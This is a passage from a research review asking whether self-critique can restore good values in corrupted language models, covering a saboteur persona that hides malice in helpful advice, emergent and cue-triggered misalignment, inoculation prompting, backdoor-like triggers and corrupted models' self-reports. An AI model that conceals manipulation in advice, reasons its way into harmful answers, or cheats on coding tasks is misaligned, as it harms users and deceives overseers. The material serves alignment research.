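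The standard test case is the ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor whose overriding aim is to make other people suffer. He makes no mistakes in reasoning and has no desires that conflict with his cruelty. Philosophers credit the example to Allan Gibbard, whose *Morality as consistency in living* (1999) responded to Korsgaard's lectures. A Kantian has to show that Caligula's aims contain a hidden contradiction. A Humean can accept that they don't, in which case more reflection would only make him better at cruelty. If the Kantians are right, a corrupted model that reasoned well enough could recover whatever values it started with, whereas on the Humean view its final values would depend on its initial ones.

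AI researchers have a similar dispute about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* questions it with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. A very intelligent agent seems unlikely to keep such an arbitrary preference, and if reason can rule it out, reason might rule out cruelty too. Street argues that the man could be coherent. But *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version of the case in which his preferences change at midnight and he regrets the agonizing operation he scheduled for Tuesday. His earlier and later selves then work against each other, and reflection could detect the conflict.

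Most corrupted models are more like this conflicted man than like Caligula. A model that gives harmful answers 20% of the time is not coherently cruel, and much of the text it learned from was written by people who object to cruelty. Making it more consistent might therefore make its good answers more common, even if the Humeans are right. The second view is more convincing for a model that has learned a complete malicious character.

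### Reflection by a malicious character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built such a character and then trained it on its own reflections. They trained three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, on 11 personas, using a separate copy of the model for each persona. Eight personas differed mainly in style or temperament, such as a sarcastic, a poetic and an over-apologetic assistant. Two were benevolent, one "loving" and the other devoted to the flourishing of humanity. The last was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

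Each persona had a constitution, usually about ten first-person statements. One of the saboteur's statements begins "I discourage empathy, compassion, and prosocial behavior". Others commit the saboteur to avoiding open hostility and relying on subtle influence.

The first stage of training was distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in view, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. The small model was then trained by direct preference optimization to prefer the larger model's in-character answers to its own.

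In the second stage, introspection, the small model produced its own training data. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten requests, such as writing a diary entry about its beliefs or describing its primary drives. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers told the copies in half of the conversations that they were free to pursue whatever they wanted, and invited the copies in the other half to reflect on themselves. They then fine-tuned the model on all 12,000 transcripts.

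To test how robust the personas were, Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 ordinary prompts. A classifier then predicted which persona had written each answer. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Steering the model's internal activity toward a persona worked much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained personas held up best on average, and introspection made them more robust than distillation alone.

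In another test, the original model answered a question in the ordinary assistant's voice, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". After distillation alone, models often slipped back into the assistant's voice, but introspection made this much rarer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, averaged over all 11 personas. It also shows how the malicious persona affected scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

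| Model | F1, distillation only (all personas) | F1, with introspection (all personas) | TruthfulQA, original → malicious | MMLU, original → malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 45.9% → 34.1% | 67.4% → 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 54.7% → 35.6% | 74.1% → 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 43.9% → 35.8% | 60.6% → 56.8% |

Maiya and colleagues give no separate F1 score for the malicious persona, so its robustness could differ from the average. They report that the persona made the models prefer to act more argumentative and less remorseful. They also suggest that the lower test scores may be intended behavior, because the constitution encourages plausible but misleading information.

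The best evidence of how introspection changed the malicious persona comes from the researchers' manual testing, in which a user asks how to assert control in a relationship. After distillation, the malicious Llama model gave advice that began like ordinary boundary-setting and went on to recommend rules that "ensure you always get your way". After introspection, it openly recommended "strategic manipulation techniques" such as inducing guilt and withholding affection. The researchers found the distilled model subtler but also more likely to lapse into the ordinary assistant. They leave open whether those lapses were part of the deception, since a saboteur might well pretend to be helpful. Introspection therefore seems to have strengthened the malicious character while making it worse at the concealment its constitution called for.

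This is good evidence that reflection can entrench a character, and probably a malicious one. It is weaker evidence about what a corrupted model would do with only its new values to guide it, because the system prompt during introspection still contained the constitution and a statement that the assistant's goals were grounded in those values. The researchers removed the principles only afterward, before training on the transcripts. A model that reads malicious principles and then describes itself as malicious may just be following instructions. The researchers also didn't ask these models to criticize a harmful answer, or to reflect under neutral or benign principles.

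Some of the gain may also come from extra training or practice with longer conversations rather than from reflection. Introspection added about 8 million tokens of training to the 6 million used in distillation, and the study did not train a control model on the same amount of other text in the same character. Each distillation example contained a single question and answer, while a sixth of the introspective transcripts were ten-turn conversations, which could help a model stay in character at the second turn.

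Another result from the same study suggests that a constitution can outweigh a model's starting dispositions. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered each model a choice between two traits, from a list of 144, and had a judge identify which one its answer expressed. The three models' rankings of the traits correlated at 0.44 on average before training on the "loving" constitution and at 0.87 afterward. If benign principles had the same effect on a corrupted model, its initial values would matter less than the second view implies. But these models started as ordinary assistants, and in the first stage of training they learned from answers written by an uncorrupted teacher model.

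Critique can also instill harmful principles. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) reports that training on critiques under an inverted constitution made a model more toxic, which fits Young's theorem on harmful constitutions.

### A harmful principle in a benign model's prompt

Harmful principles have much less effect when they appear only in the prompt of an aligned model. In the *Reflect* test, the model given a "harmfulness" principle answered in a combative tone but did not comply with truly harmful requests. It refused 12% of all requests, even though the constitution still called for helpfulness. The judge gave it an average harmlessness score of 4.68 out of 5, compared with 4.95 under the ordinary constitution. Its helpfulness and honesty scores were also exactly 4.68, so the scores are less informative than the researchers' own reading of the answers.

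The model reflected on a harmful principle and stayed mostly benign, which fits the second view's prediction that a model will interpret principles through the values it already has. It adopted a harsher tone, which its training apparently tolerated, and ignored the rest of the principle. A corrupted model might treat a benign constitution the same way, becoming more polite while still giving harmful advice. Howe and Carroll's retrained Llama model went further and twisted a safety constitution to justify harmful answers.

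The two cases may not be symmetrical, however. Developers train their models extensively to refuse harmful requests, including requests that come with instructions to ignore the rules. The model's resistance to the harmful principle may come from that training rather than from a general tendency of models to preserve their values. A model corrupted by a few thousand examples of bad medical advice has had no comparable training to resist benign principles, so it may adopt them more easily than an aligned model adopts harmful ones.

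### Stated preferences about self-modification

If reflection preserves a model's values, models should want to keep the traits that training has given them. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reports a survey of 22 models from five developers, most of them leading models in late 2025. The author asked each model how much it would want to be modified to have more of each of 173 traits, and how much it would want to have less, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly want), with five repetitions of each question. The author also scored every trait from −2 (clearly misaligned, such as "deceptive") to +2 (clearly aligned, such as "honest"), then calculated how closely the models' answers followed these scores.

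Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, more harmful or more power-seeking. On other traits, models from different developers differed widely. The correlation with the alignment scores was 0.72 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.73 for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, but only 0.04 for xAI's Grok 4.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the correlation arises because words for aligned traits sound more pleasant. Correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and to −0.29 for Grok 4.1.

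The author concludes that developers have to aim for alignment because models don't reach it on their own. If they did, models from all five developers should have converged on similar preferences. Instead, the models' preferences seem to depend on how their developers trained them, which fits the view that reflection serves whatever values a model has. However, the models all opposed the worst traits, which fits the recovery view better.

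The survey provides little evidence about reflection, because nobody had deliberately corrupted these models and most questions called for a quick rating. However, when Grok 4.1 reasoned before answering, its correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.19, a small move toward alignment. Its preferences still leaned toward misaligned traits after the correction for pleasant-sounding words.

All of these results rely on self-report, which can differ from behavior. GPT-4o opposed becoming more manipulative or sycophantic, although users have widely criticized it for flattering them. Grok 4.1 rated the same trait 1 on some runs and 5 on others, so it may have had no stable preference to preserve. The scoring also treats obedience and docility as aligned and autonomy as misaligned, so a model that wanted to be honest and independent would lose points for wanting independence.

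### How stepping back could change a model's priorities

Values that are not reflectively stable may survive only because the model never examines them. Lucassen and colleagues explain how a model might come to examine its values. An agent on a long task has what they call a planning stack, with its broadest goals at the top and its immediate steps at the bottom. When a step isn't working, the agent has to step back, dropping the lower items and planning again from a higher one. Ideally, it would do this exactly when replanning with everything it now knows would change what it does next.

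Suppose a coding assistant's top goal is to do what its user wants, but it would reject that goal if it ever considered it. It will behave well as long as it reconsiders only which function to write or which library to use. But a general habit of reconsidering its choices could eventually lead it to question the top goal, and its priorities would then change suddenly. Lucassen and colleagues worry about this happening to aligned models. The same process could help a corrupted model if its harmful goal is the one it would reject on examination.

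They looked for signs of this in OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. In one experiment, the models began solving quadratic equations by factoring and had to switch to the quadratic formula if that failed. The researchers interrupted the work at intervals and asked whether to change approach. GPT-4 increasingly recommended a change just before the point where it had made one, which suggests that it reconsidered its approach at roughly the right time. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. Another experiment tested whether models could find the best-paying of three slot machines. None did so reliably, and the results showed no clear trend with model size.

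The last experiment concerned preferences that form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent with such preferences can lose money, because a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and lead it back to where it began. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the strategy game Dominion and then pointed out any cycles. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

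Lucassen and colleagues infer that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they examine them. The evidence is thin, since preferences about playing cards are very different from moral values and both models are now several generations old. Even if the trend is real, it does not favor good values over bad ones. An agent can break a cycle of three preferences by reversing any one of them, and each repair leaves it equally consistent. Similarly, a corrupted model that notices a conflict between its harmful advice and its usual helpfulness could give up the advice or conclude that it never cared about being helpful, and consistency alone does not determine which.

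## The view that self-correction changes answers and leaves values in place

A model can also write a better answer without recovering good values or defending bad ones. Its training data contains many warnings, apologies and statements of principle, and an instruction to be moral makes similar text more likely. On this view, self-critique produces a moral answer much as a request for a sonnet produces a sonnet, and neither request affects what the model writes the rest of the time.

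A critique instruction in the prompt changes how likely a model is to give each answer, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model goes back to its old answers once the instruction is gone. If values are dispositions that persist between conversations, then it is true almost by definition that this kind of self-critique leaves them in place. Training on the revised answers does change the weights, and the view's prediction for that case could more easily turn out to be wrong. It predicts that the retrained model will give good answers to most prompts but harmful ones to prompts that resemble the corrupting data.

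### The superficial hypothesis

The view took shape in 2024 in research on moral self-correction, in which a model revises biased or toxic output on request. A typical instruction is "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, tested such instructions on Mistral 7B, a small open model that they chose because it had no safety training. In some tests, the model answered questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes a bisexual friend and a gay friend with very different dating experiences and asks which of them is always cheating on a partner. The right answer is that nobody can tell. In another test, the model had to continue a sentence without toxic language.

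The instructions improved the answers in every test. To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers measured how closely its hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next) pointed in a direction associated with toxicity or bias. Self-correction lowered the toxicity measure only from about 1.03 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2. In the question tests, the output of the attention heads, which move information between words, became less biased with each round. The output of the feed-forward layers, which researchers often regard as the model's store of knowledge, became more biased than it had been without any instruction. Even when the instruction included the correct answer and the model always gave it, signs of bias remained.

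Liu and colleagues therefore proposed that moral self-correction is superficial, meaning that the model gives a more moral answer when instructed but does not recognize what was wrong with the old one or remove the immoral content from its hidden states. They wrote that the instruction only adds a "conditional probability path" toward moral output. They also read the model's revisions of 300 continuations and found that it usually added harmless text and kept the toxic phrase. One continuation reported that a footballer had been suspended for calling her opponents "a bunch of cowards". The revision repeated the phrase and added that many people had found it insensitive.

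The phrase is a quotation, and adding context is a reasonable way to report it, so this example is weaker evidence than it looks. It is also unclear how much the hidden states should change. A model may have to represent a stereotype to avoid it, and a small shift in the right direction can have a large effect. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that self-correction draws only on the model's internal knowledge, and treats this as strong evidence that self-correction is superficial. But self-critique also draws on internal knowledge in Young's recovery view, so this evidence doesn't favor either view.

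Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, reasoned that a model with an innate ability to correct itself should be sensitive to the moral difference between its answers. Instructions raised Mistral's share of unbiased answers to questions about age from 59% to 87%. But for four of the six kinds of bias they examined, self-correction made the model worse at naming the group that the question stereotyped. They also showed the model two of its own continuations of a sentence and asked which was less toxic. Its success rate was lower on this task than on making its continuations less toxic. They concluded that the ability rests on shallow associations and does not come from pretraining. The toxicity comparison is imperfect because they picked the two continuations at random from all rounds of revision, so some pairs may have differed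 very little.

A follow-up paper, *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), examined cases in which models had successfully corrected a biased answer. When asked whether a text stereotyped a particular group, the models were right in at most 67% of these cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned small models on short texts that described a situation, stated that it involved a stereotype, and gave the fair action to take. Removing the action made the models much worse at self-correction, while removing the statement about the stereotype usually made them better. A longer explanation of the stereotype made nearly all of them worse than they had been before training. Anthropic found the opposite with Claude Sonnet 4, which learned more from answers that discussed the ethics of a choice.

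Model size may explain the difference. None of the models in these studies had more than about 8 billion parameters, and small models may depend on shortcuts that larger ones don't need. The studies also used uncorrupted models and mostly concerned stereotypes. They are good evidence that a model can improve an answer without being able to identify what was wrong with it, but they don't establish that every model corrects itself this way.

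### Producing the same shift by hand

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that a modest internal shift can account for the effect of a self-correction prompt. They had six small open models continue a sentence and then revise the result to be either respectful or toxic. In a parallel test, the models described an action and revised it to follow or violate a social norm. For each kind of revision, the researchers calculated the shift in the model's internal activity:

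ℓ = (average activity over the revised answer) − (average activity over the original answer).

They compared ℓ with a steering vector, the difference between the model's average activity on benign texts and on harmful ones. Benign revisions shifted the activity along this vector, and harmful revisions shifted it the opposite way. A neutral instruction to be more concise had a weaker effect, and random directions showed almost no similarity to ℓ. The pattern held when the steering vector came from a different collection of texts.

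Lee and colleagues then added ℓ directly to a model's activity as it read a new prompt with no instruction to revise. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the instruction had. The comparison somewhat favors adding ℓ, because it uses the best result from the layers and strengths they tried. Still, it shows that a model can get the benefit of self-correction without criticizing anything.

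The same procedure also worked in reverse. In Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction to be respectful lowered the average toxicity score from 0.57 to 0.19 in one round, and the instruction to be toxic raised it from 0.02 to 0.78. The average moral score of the model's actions rose from 0.87 to 0.99 or fell from 0.88 to 0.09, depending on the request. A model that follows its context rather than its values would be expected to behave this way. However, the two directions were not entirely alike, because the toxic instruction raised the score only to 0.12 when the researchers left out a sentence demanding hate speech or profanity, whereas the respectful instruction worked just as well without its matching sentence.

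This kind of shift disappears when the prompt or the added vector is removed, so it is not a change of values. Values are supposed to explain how an agent behaves across many situations, including when nobody has asked it to behave well. If a corrupted model gives sound medical advice during a critique and dangerous advice in the next conversation, its values have stayed the same throughout.

### Conditional misalignment

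Training on benign answers can make the shift to benign behavior last, but perhaps not in every context. Dubiński and colleagues tested three treatments for emergent misalignment: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterward, and giving the bad behavior an innocent explanation in the training prompt. They did not use self-critique, but constitutional AI includes fine-tuning on benign revisions, so it could also fail to change behavior in some contexts.

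In one mixing experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes that were normal except for the 20% that were for fish or seafood, which contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the question specified the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, and when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said the model's maritime advice included stealing cargo from ships. The misalignment had spread from recipes to advice in general, but only when the question involved the sea.

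The models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations passed the standard tests even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, but they failed when the system prompt included an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table compares how often models gave misaligned answers on standard tests and on prompts that contained a cue from training.

| Treatment | Model | Without cue | With cue |
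|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
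| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Wrong trivia answers from another model, with an instruction to give them | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 21.6% |
| Wrong trivia answers from the model itself, with an instruction to give them | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 11.6% |

Later training on good conversations left the least misalignment. With the cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. These answers came from two of the eight test questions, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was still far below the 25% that the same cue produced in the model trained on 90% insecure code. This shows that the training weakened the harmful behavior under the cue and did not merely hide it, although the result is often a reason to call such training superficial. The training was less effective in other models. GPT-4.1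 still gave substantial misaligned answers under the cue after 10,000 good conversations, and some misalignment persisted in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000.

Inoculation prompting is one of the innocent explanations. Developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits the bad behavior, then remove it when they use the model. The instruction is meant to let the model fit the data without becoming generally malicious. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model behaved well without a system prompt, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misalignment back.

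An inoculated model can even show the behavior more often, when given the training instruction again, than a model trained without it. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with 90 innocuous answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When a question used the format of those answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this, but restoring the instruction afterward raised the rate to almost 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in some models.

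Two changes made inoculation work better. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers, rather than another model's, cut its misalignment under the exact training instruction by about half and eliminated it under slightly altered instructions. This did not help Qwen3-32B in a similar test. The other change was to include the reasoning behind each wrong answer, typically that the user wanted a wrong answer. This reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the training instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. Self-critique also has a model write its own training data and give reasons, so it might leave less conditional misalignment than training on ready-made conversations does. However, the reasoning in this experiment excused bad answers, while a critique explains why they are bad.

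### Why some cues work and how training can remove them

Prompts that look harmless or even opposed to the training instruction can act as cues because the model may represent them similarly to that instruction. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned two Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice, using the same "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. On average, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the instruction restored. The researchers then tried many other prompts and recorded the model's hidden state just before it began to answer.

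The closer this state was to the model's average state during training, the more misalignment the prompt tended to produce. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for a measure of how similar the prompts were in meaning. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which probably exaggerates the difference. They also did not test whether the similarity between states causes the misalignment. If it does, rereading the training data would not be enough to guess every cue, because the similarity that matters is between the model's internal states.

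Further training can remove much of the effect of a known cue. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) began with inoculated models that had learned to give reckless advice about extreme sports. With the training instruction restored, 29% to 40% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The researchers collected up to 200 answers that each model gave without the instruction, then trained that model to give the same answers with the instruction present. Misalignment under the instruction fell to near zero in all three models. A control model that received the same amount of training on ordinary instructions improved much less, so additional training alone does not explain the improvement.

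The repair extended to prompts not used in training. The extreme sports models gave at most 3% misaligned answers to paraphrases of the instruction and indirect invitations to play a bad character. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice still gave a notable share of misaligned answers only to a prompt that openly asked for malice. Obeying such a prompt is weak evidence of corruption, since an uncorrupted model might obey it too.

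This is the best evidence against a pessimistic version of the superficial view, on which benign training can only confine harmful behavior to certain contexts. A model's good behavior in one context can replace its bad behavior in another. But the method copies whatever the model does without the cue, so it suits a model that is already benign in ordinary conversation. Gautam and colleagues note earlier work in which consistency training reinforced existing misalignment. The researchers also knew the cue, which a developer who had corrupted a model by accident might not.

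### Whether a lasting change of context is a change of values

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans said that a treated model is still misaligned but will "only express that misalignment in a smaller range of contexts". It is unclear what the misalignment consists of in the contexts where the model does not express it. According to the persona selection hypothesis, a model's values belong to the character it plays. The training that originally made the Assistant benign also worked by making one character more likely than others. If nothing beneath the characters has values of its own, then a lasting change in which character appears may be the only kind of value change a language model can undergo. If that change is superficial, then so is the alignment of every aligned model, since even uncorrupted models can turn toxic on request.

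This is a strong objection to the argument from hidden states. If every model contains the material for both good and bad characters, traces of bias inside a model are weak evidence that self-correction left its values in place. But the objection does not apply to self-critique that works only while the instruction is in the prompt, because the effect ends when the instruction is removed.

Under this objection, value change from training is a matter of degree and can be measured against the uncorrupted model. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked to reply as a Python string. A corrupted copy that still gives some after treatment has not fully recovered, whatever one thinks its values are. On this account, a change that covers only contexts resembling the repair is superficial, and it becomes a correction as it extends to the remaining contexts.

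The view would therefore be hard to defend if a corrupted model critiqued itself and then behaved like its uncorrupted original in contexts the critique never covered. The recovery would have to hold when the prompt contained cues from the corrupting data and no instruction to critique. This is demanding, because the triggers that researchers deliberately built into "sleeper agent" models still worked after several kinds of safety training. The recovery would also have to extend to new domains. For example, if a model corrupted with bad medical advice critiqued only its medical answers, its advice about money and relationships should improve as well.

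Long tasks may be the hardest case, because most self-critique examines a single answer, while an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became broadly misaligned. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the models no longer showed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

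## Can a corrupted model recognize its own harm?

For self-critique to correct a corrupted model, the model has to recognize the harm in its own answers and treat that harm as a reason to change them. If it misses the harm, it will leave a dangerous answer unchanged, and if it recognizes the harm but approves of it, it may keep the answer or make it worse. The recovery view is right only if a corrupted model can complete both steps. The view that reflection serves existing values predicts that the model will fail at the second. On the superficial view, the model could write a convincing criticism without doing either.

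This question involves four abilities, which can come apart. A model trained on bad medical advice might be able to:

- describe itself, by answering whether it is a harmful or a harmless assistant;
- recognize its own output, by picking out which of two answers about weight loss it wrote;
- rate harm, by judging how dangerous a near-starvation diet would be;
- disapprove of harm, by preferring the safer answer because it is safer.

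Self-critique depends mainly on rating and disapproval, which Young's judgment direction combines into a single preference. A model can find faults in an answer without knowing who wrote it. How the model describes itself may still matter, because a model that considers itself safe might not look for faults.

Corruption doesn't seem to reduce models' general knowledge. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models trained on wrong answers scored within about one percentage point of the original on MMLU. Bastos Costa and Vicente found no detectable loss on the same test in four model families trained on insecure code. A high MMLU score doesn't establish good moral judgment, but if a corrupted critic fails, a general loss of ability is unlikely to be the reason. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models were five to eight points worse than a control model at following instructions,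 which could make them less reliable at applying a constitution.

### Self-reports during corruption and recovery

Laurène Vaugrante, Anietta Weckauff and Thilo Hagendorff, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves change with their behavior. They corrupted OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano by fine-tuning them on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to realign each corrupted model, without self-critique, by training it on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code. Including the three originals, they had 15 models to compare.

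The researchers measured each model's harmfulness, intentions and self-assessment, all on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). For harmfulness, they collected ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts, and a judge scored the most harmful of the ten. For intentions, they had the model choose between two options in hypothetical scenarios, such as reducing harm as far as possible or accepting it when it served the model's goals. For self-assessment, they asked the model in four formats whether it was good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on. In the indirect format, the prompt stated that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, and the researchers recorded which language the model used.

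The original models scored close to 0 on all three measures. The models corrupted with trivia averaged 0.71 for harmfulness, 0.90 for intentions and 0.67 for self-assessment, and those corrupted with code averaged 0.39, 0.23 and 0.38. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation was 0.90 between harmfulness and intentions, 0.79 between harmfulness and self-assessment, and 0.89 between intentions and self-assessment. The table shows how each score changed from the corrupted model to the realigned one.

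| Model and corrupting data | Harmfulness | Intentions | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.69 → 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.94 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.79 → 0.08 | 0.65 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.02 | 0.51 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.27 → 0.06 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
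| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.13 | 0.35 → 0.23 |

In the smaller trivia models, self-reports recovered well before behavior did. After realignment, the nano model described itself as almost harmless and nearly always chose the harmless option in the scenarios, but its harmfulness score had fallen only from 0.73 to 0.60. A developer who relied on its self-report would have stopped the repair too early. In the mini model corrupted with code, by contrast, behavior improved while self-assessment stayed the same.

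Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured harmfulness. They scored the worst of ten answers, so a model that is usually harmless could get a high score and still fairly describe itself as mostly harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model rated itself as much more harmful before realignment, when its harmfulness score was only somewhat higher.

The correlation of 0.79 also depends heavily on the extreme cases. Without the three original models and the three corrupted with trivia, the published averages give a rank correlation of only about 0.2 between harmfulness and self-assessment. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but the self-reports seem to distinguish a badly corrupted model from a normal one better than they rank the models in between. Those intermediate models matter most for self-critique because a model partway through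 repair falls in that range.

The intentions measure comes closest to testing disapproval. The trivia models described themselves as harmful and chose the harmful option 90% of the time, so they showed little sign of objecting to harm. The code models chose it only 23% of the time. The two groups differed in a similar way on a questionnaire about moral attitudes, scored from −0.5, the orientation typical of the original models, to 0.5, the opposite orientation. For caring about harm to others, the original models averaged −0.43, the code models −0.37 and the trivia models 0.15. Code training seems to have left the models' stated opposition to harm largely in place, even though it made their answers more harmful.

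### Coherent and inverted personas

Weckauff and colleagues found a sharper version of this contrast in their six fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B. When asked whether they were more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system, the copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned system. The copies trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of 150 trials.

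The difference in behavior was much smaller. When the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question, the models that called themselves misaligned gave a harmful answer to 87% to 93% of the questions. For the models that called themselves aligned, the figures were 65% for insecure code, 97% for security advice and 92% for legal advice. Weckauff and colleagues call a model's persona coherent if its self-description matches its harmful behavior, and inverted if it behaves harmfully but describes itself as aligned.

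The two groups also differed when asked whether they would be more likely to produce their own answer or an alternative. The medical, financial and sports models chose their own highly harmful answers 88%, 99% and 93% of the time, but chose their own harmless answers at rates near or below chance. The insecure-code model did the reverse, choosing its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and 14% of the time when it was highly harmful. The security and legal models followed the same pattern as the insecure-code model.

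A model could pass this test, which the researchers called output recognition, without recognizing its own answers. They had the original Qwen model write each alternative to be harmful if the real answer was harmless, and vice versa. A model that always picks the more harmful text will therefore seem to recognize its harmful answers perfectly and its harmless ones not at all. This is probably close to what happened, since Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that corruption usually reduced models' recognition of their own neutral news summaries to about chance. The test is better evidence of what kind of answer a model treats as typical of itself than of whether it recognizes its own answers. It also shows that both kinds of model can tell a very harmful answer from a harmless one, because they could not otherwise have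 chosen so consistently.

The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 70B. The copies trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description in 95%, 81% and 76% of trials, while those trained on code, security and legal data chose the aligned one in 99%, 90% and 86%. The financial model picked its own highly harmful answers 90% of the time, compared with 25% for the code model. The medical and legal models were closer together, at 67% and 41%, so the two personas may be the ends of a range rather than separate types.

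The choice between two descriptions also exaggerates how aligned the inverted models rate themselves. On the graded self-assessment, these models scored 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen model. They had evidently detected some change but could not express it when choosing between two extremes. The wording of the descriptions may also have affected the choice. One of the misaligned descriptions was of an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary, and a model that gives dangerous legal advice in a professional tone might superficially resemble a "cautious AI assistant" more closely. Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have responded to such features, but note that the answer-choice test separated the same two groups.

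It is unclear why some datasets produce a coherent persona and others an inverted one. In both studies, insecure code left models with a moderately misaligned self-assessment. One possible explanation is that bad code and bad legal advice look like a competent professional's mistakes, while reckless advice about money or health suggests a reckless character. But the harm in all six datasets is fairly subtle, and nobody has tested this explanation.

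### How accurately corrupted models rate harm

All six models shared the bias already described for the medical model, so their harm ratings did not divide into two groups. They rated harmful answers too low and harmless ones too high on the scale from 1 to 5. The bias also appeared when Weckauff and colleagues asked each model to predict its rating before answering, and seeing the answer improved the ratings only modestly. The models made the same errors when rating one another's answers, so the bias did not come from favoring their own. The financial model made the largest error, typically rating entirely harmless answers about two points too high.

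A malicious character might rate answers this way because harmful advice seems normal to it and harmless advice seems odd. But a model that can't tell how harmful an answer is, and so guesses scores near 3, will also underrate the 5s and overrate the 1s (regression to the mean). The researchers could have separated these explanations by having the original Qwen model rate the same answers. If its errors were equally large, corruption would not be the cause.

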